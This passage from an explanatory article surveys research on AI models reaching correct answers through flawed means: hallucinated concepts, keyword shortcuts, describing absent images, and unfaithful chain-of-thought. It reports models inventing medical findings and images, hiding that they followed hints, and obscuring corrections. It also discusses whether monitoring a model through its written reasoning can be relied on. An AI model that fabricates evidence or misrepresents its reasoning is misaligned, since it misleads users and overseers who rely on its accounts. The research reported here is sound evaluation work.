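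Scallop, a trained system, can reach correct answers from incorrect concepts. Stein and colleagues looked at cases that Scallop got right and a prompted Gemini model got wrong. Scallop's concepts were correct in 16% of these cases for leaves, 14% for questions about scenes of coloured objects, and none for family relationships described in text. In one family story, Scallop's network output a made-up fact, that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the program derived the right answer from it.

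Stein and colleagues call this symbol hallucination. The term covers both reasoning shortcuts and cases where a faulty program gives the right answer only when the concepts are wrong. The car described earlier, whose rules omitted stop signs, had the same problem.

Those percentages come from a sample that favours hallucinated concepts, so they are not overall error rates. When a program is faulty, a model with correct concepts gets the wrong answer, and the case enters the sample if Scallop's wrong concepts happen to produce the right one. Marconato and colleagues also describe symbol hallucination as a failure of prompted models that write their own concepts and programs, but these figures come from a trained network, which was compared with the prompted model.

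A prompted model has one clear advantage because it learned what "serrated" means from a vast amount of other material, so the leaf program isn't its only source for the word. Marconato and colleagues expect such training to work partly like annotated concepts and partly like training on many tasks at once. Prompted models beat the trained systems by 39 points on family relationships and 15 on coloured objects, but lost on the other three tasks.

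### Keyword matching in two-step questions

An older example comes from question answering. HotpotQA is a dataset of 113,000 questions, each meant to require facts from two Wikipedia articles. One question asks what Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted by the football body IFFHS in 1992. A model is supposed to find that his father is Peter Schmeichel, then that Peter was voted the "World's Best Goalkeeper". But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question mentions such a vote, so a model can find the answer by searching for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", without identifying his father.

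In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 sampled questions that link two articles. They then added paragraphs with decoy answers, such as an unrelated person voted "World's Best Defender". A standard network's share of exactly correct answers fell from 42% to 27%. Training on questions with decoys raised it to 38%. When the training also marked which sentences contained the evidence, the network got 45% right with or without decoys.

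Marking the evidence helped because, like annotating concepts for a neuro-symbolic predictor, it rewards the intermediate step as well as the answer. The networks were small, built for question answering, and much weaker than current language models.

### Where the formal theory applies

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the label depends on the image only through the predicted concepts: y = β(c). A language model that writes steps r before its answer y instead has a distribution

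p(y | x, r),

where x is the original question. The model can still read the question while it writes the answer, so it can bypass its own steps. In this respect it resembles the concept-based models with a side channel described earlier.

The theory also needs a finite list of concepts, a known rule and a list of the combinations in the training data. A developer who uses a language model only to name concepts for a fixed program, and fine-tunes it on labels, has all three, so the counts apply as before. If the developer only prompts the model, no training on labels pushes it towards a shortcut, but correct labels are still weak evidence that it names the concepts correctly. Someone who checks only "stop" and "go" can't tell which of the 27 maps a prompted model uses.

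Marconato and colleagues leave open whether language models that produce the whole answer themselves have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. They suggest that keyword matching may be related to joint reasoning shortcuts in which the concepts are correct but the learned rule is wrong. The evidence so far is experimental.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, asked language models that accept images about images that were not provided. Its 200 questions, such as which type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray", cover 20 categories. A sound response would point out that the image is missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, instead confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly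 use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

The invented details included car number plates and medical findings. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from images that didn't exist, it reported disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than normal results. If a patient's photo fails to upload, such a model could diagnose skin cancer without an image.

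Asadi and colleagues then gave four models six standard benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. Some of this is luck. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a model that normally gets 75% right would keep two thirds of its score by tossing a coin. Still, the results on three multiple-choice benchmarks are well above chance:

| Benchmark (accuracy by chance) | Model | With images | Without images | With images, filtered questions |
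|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, academic subjects (25%) | GPT-5.1 | 76% | 48% | 67% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 45% | 73% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, medicine (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 66% | 44% | 41% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| MicroVQA, microscopy (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 62% | 44% | 15% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 69% | 32% | 23% |

Asadi and colleagues state that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Their own counts, which the table uses, contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on the medical and microscopy questions, where images added 40 and 37 points.

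For the last column, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of the questions. This filter is severe, because even three models guessing at random among five options would remove 49% of the questions. All three models also gave wrong answers to every remaining question without the image, so a model that falls back on that answer will fail. This may explain why GPT-5.1 scored below chance on microscopy. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the filtered scores only to compare the three models with one another.

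The researchers trained a small text-only model on a large set of chest X-ray questions, without the images. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Presumably it had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written, which the radiologists had no chance to study.

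That is an input shortcut like the watermark, except that the models use the wording of the question. Their explanations seldom mentioned the wording and instead falsely described an image that would justify the answer, which makes the shortcut harder to notice. Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking it to guess lowered its accuracy on all three benchmarks in the table, so evaluators who test this way will underestimate how much a model can do without the image. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models ignore images they do receive, and the table shows that images often help.

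### Errors planted in the reasoning

Researchers can test how much a model relies on written steps by changing those steps. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginnings of solutions to school maths problems and asked them to finish each one. For each type of change, they tested each model on 100 problems, once with the original beginning and once with the altered one.

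| Change to the partial solution | Average accuracy, original | Average accuracy, altered | Largest drop for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong calculation | 96% | 78% | 58 points |
| Different units | 95% | 86% | 33 points |
| A false equation credited to the problem's author | 96% | 94% | 17 points |
| Missing steps | 95% | 93% | 15 points |
| Irrelevant extra information | 98% | 97% | 6 points |

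Wrong calculations hurt small models most. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not fall. One altered solution stated that 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out a planted error, called it a typo and recalculated.

GPT-4o-mini's wrong answer shows that it used the written step. A right answer after a planted error doesn't show that a model ignores its steps, because a careful solver should reject a false one. But readers need to see the correction in the text. Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes and gave the right number, but it never identified the wrong one, so a reader who saw only its final solution would not learn that it had rejected an earlier step.

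The figures for units are less reliable because many of the problems didn't specify a unit. An answer of 14,400 seconds instead of 4 hours counted as wrong, although the two are equal. The experiment also tested how models react to steps somebody else had written, which may differ from how they use their own.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. A common test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a remark suggesting one of the options, and checks whether a model that follows the hint acknowledges it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time. When a model doesn't acknowledge the hint, its written reasoning presents the answer as the result of other considerations,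 though the answer is still correct if the hint is.

A more direct test changes the model's internal state. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small models chains of made-up facts. For example, if the rival of Dax is Grunkum and the mentor of Grunkum is Velo, who is the mentor of Dax's rival? The model had to write each intermediate name before the answer. The experiment then had four steps:

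1. Run the model on the original facts and keep the run only if the answer is correct.
2. Change one fact so that an intermediate name becomes, say, Plim, run the model again and record its internal activity where it writes "Plim".
3. Repeat the original run, but insert the recorded activity where the model had written "Grunkum".
4. Check whether the answer changes to the name of Plim's mentor.

If it does, the model was using the step it had written. In Qwen3-4B, this happened in 76.9% of 851 tests, compared with 11.3% when the researchers inserted the same activity at a random position. Changing the underlying fact inside the model's reading of the prompt had the predicted effect 83% of the time, so 76.9% is close to the most the method could be expected to find.

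The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its reasoning steps. Its answer changed as predicted in 54.8% of tests, and the rate fell from 68% for chains of two facts to 30% for chains of six. The experiment kept only correct runs, so the answers were correct and the steps looked correct, but many of those steps apparently did not affect the answer.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also tried the usual method of editing the written name and letting the model continue. In Qwen3-4B, this changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases, and they conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness by about 11 points. Part of the difference may arise because inserting activity at one layer leaves traces of the original name in earlier layers, which makes it a weaker intervention than replacing the word. The tasks were artificial, and much larger models may behave differently.

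Correctness is a poor guide to faithfulness in more natural tasks too. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between correctness and faithfulness across several models and datasets. However, unfaithfulness in the answer step was correlated with uncertainty about the answer (rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80). A model's uncertainty can therefore give developers some warning of unfaithful reasoning that its accuracy score can't.

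### Evidence for real intermediate steps

The same experiments are also evidence that written reasoning influences a model's answer. In Qwen3-4B, about three quarters of the steps affected the answer in exactly the way their content implied. A model that only matched patterns between question and answer would not respond so specifically to a substituted name.

Other studies find intermediate results inside the networks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, reports that symbolic representations of intermediate results have emerged in models not designed to have them. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the concepts a model uses internally when it answers directly with those it uses when it reasons in writing. The two sets largely overlapped across five models and four datasets. The researchers then removed the shared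 concepts to measure how much the answer depended on them, and found that this varied by layer. Some of the concepts that mattered most never appeared in the written reasoning, so a model can compute a real intermediate step without reporting it.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work from 2025 suggesting that models tend to reason faithfully when they couldn't solve the task without writing the steps down. On easier tasks, according to another study it cites, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on its answer. Monitoring a model through its reasoning should therefore work better on hard problems than on easy ones. Qwen3-1.7B is a counterexample, because its steps mattered less as its reasoning chains grew longer.

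### One correct answer and four in a row

Evaluators can look for unsound methods without seeing any reasoning by asking the same question in several ways. A model that relies on a coincidence in the wording should fail when the wording changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this principle. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once.

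The best five of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and each solved every question family at least once. When they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

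For the best models, occasional random errors could produce most of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, gets four in a row right 89% of the time. At 96% and 98%, the figures are 85% and 92%, close to the observed range. If the errors had come from a few families that a model always got wrong, the consistent score would have stayed near the single-try score. The drop therefore suggests occasional failures of an ability the models have, more than a missing concept or a systematic shortcut. This matters for anyone who automates a task, since a 3% chance of error per run makes several errors likely over hundreds of runs.

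Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than with text.

Consistency can't establish that a model's reasoning is sound. The driving model with swapped names, for example, is consistently right until the rule changes. Variants can expose a flawed but consistent method only if they include cases where that method gives the wrong answer, as Jiang and Bansal's decoy paragraphs did.

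### Answers that need no trust in the reasoning

For some tasks, it doesn't matter how the model found the answer because anyone can check it. If a model factors 8,633 as 89 × 97, a person can confirm this by multiplying. The factors would be right even if the model had guessed them or written a nonsensical explanation.

Mathematical proofs can have the same property. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a dispute over whether models truly reason. One side cites sudden failures on simple problems, and the other cites gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can ignore that dispute if the proof is in a form that a computer can check. Proof checkers such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules.

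Kelly and colleagues give two recent examples from AI research. One is formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. The other is a reported Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which states that the points where each function in a certain family equals zero all lie on one line, apart from some known exceptions.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement of a checked proof means what they think it means. If the formal definition of the family accidentally left out some of the functions, Lean could accept a proof that covers only the remaining ones, and the original problem would remain open even though the theorem had the right name. Other mistakes would become apparent. If somebody forgot to exclude the known exceptions, the statement would be false and no valid proof would exist.

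This is again a question of whether a name matches its meaning, but it is easier to settle than for a learned concept, because the definitions in Lean are written out in full and specialists can read them line by line. The stop-sign proofs by Xie and colleagues used a trained network as the definition of a stop sign, and nobody can read a network that way.

Few everyday outputs come with a check this strong. Passing tests shows only that a program works on the tested inputs. A diagnosis or a decision to keep driving depends on facts about a patient or a road that a proof checker can't access, so someone has to look at the X-ray or the road to find out whether the answer is right.
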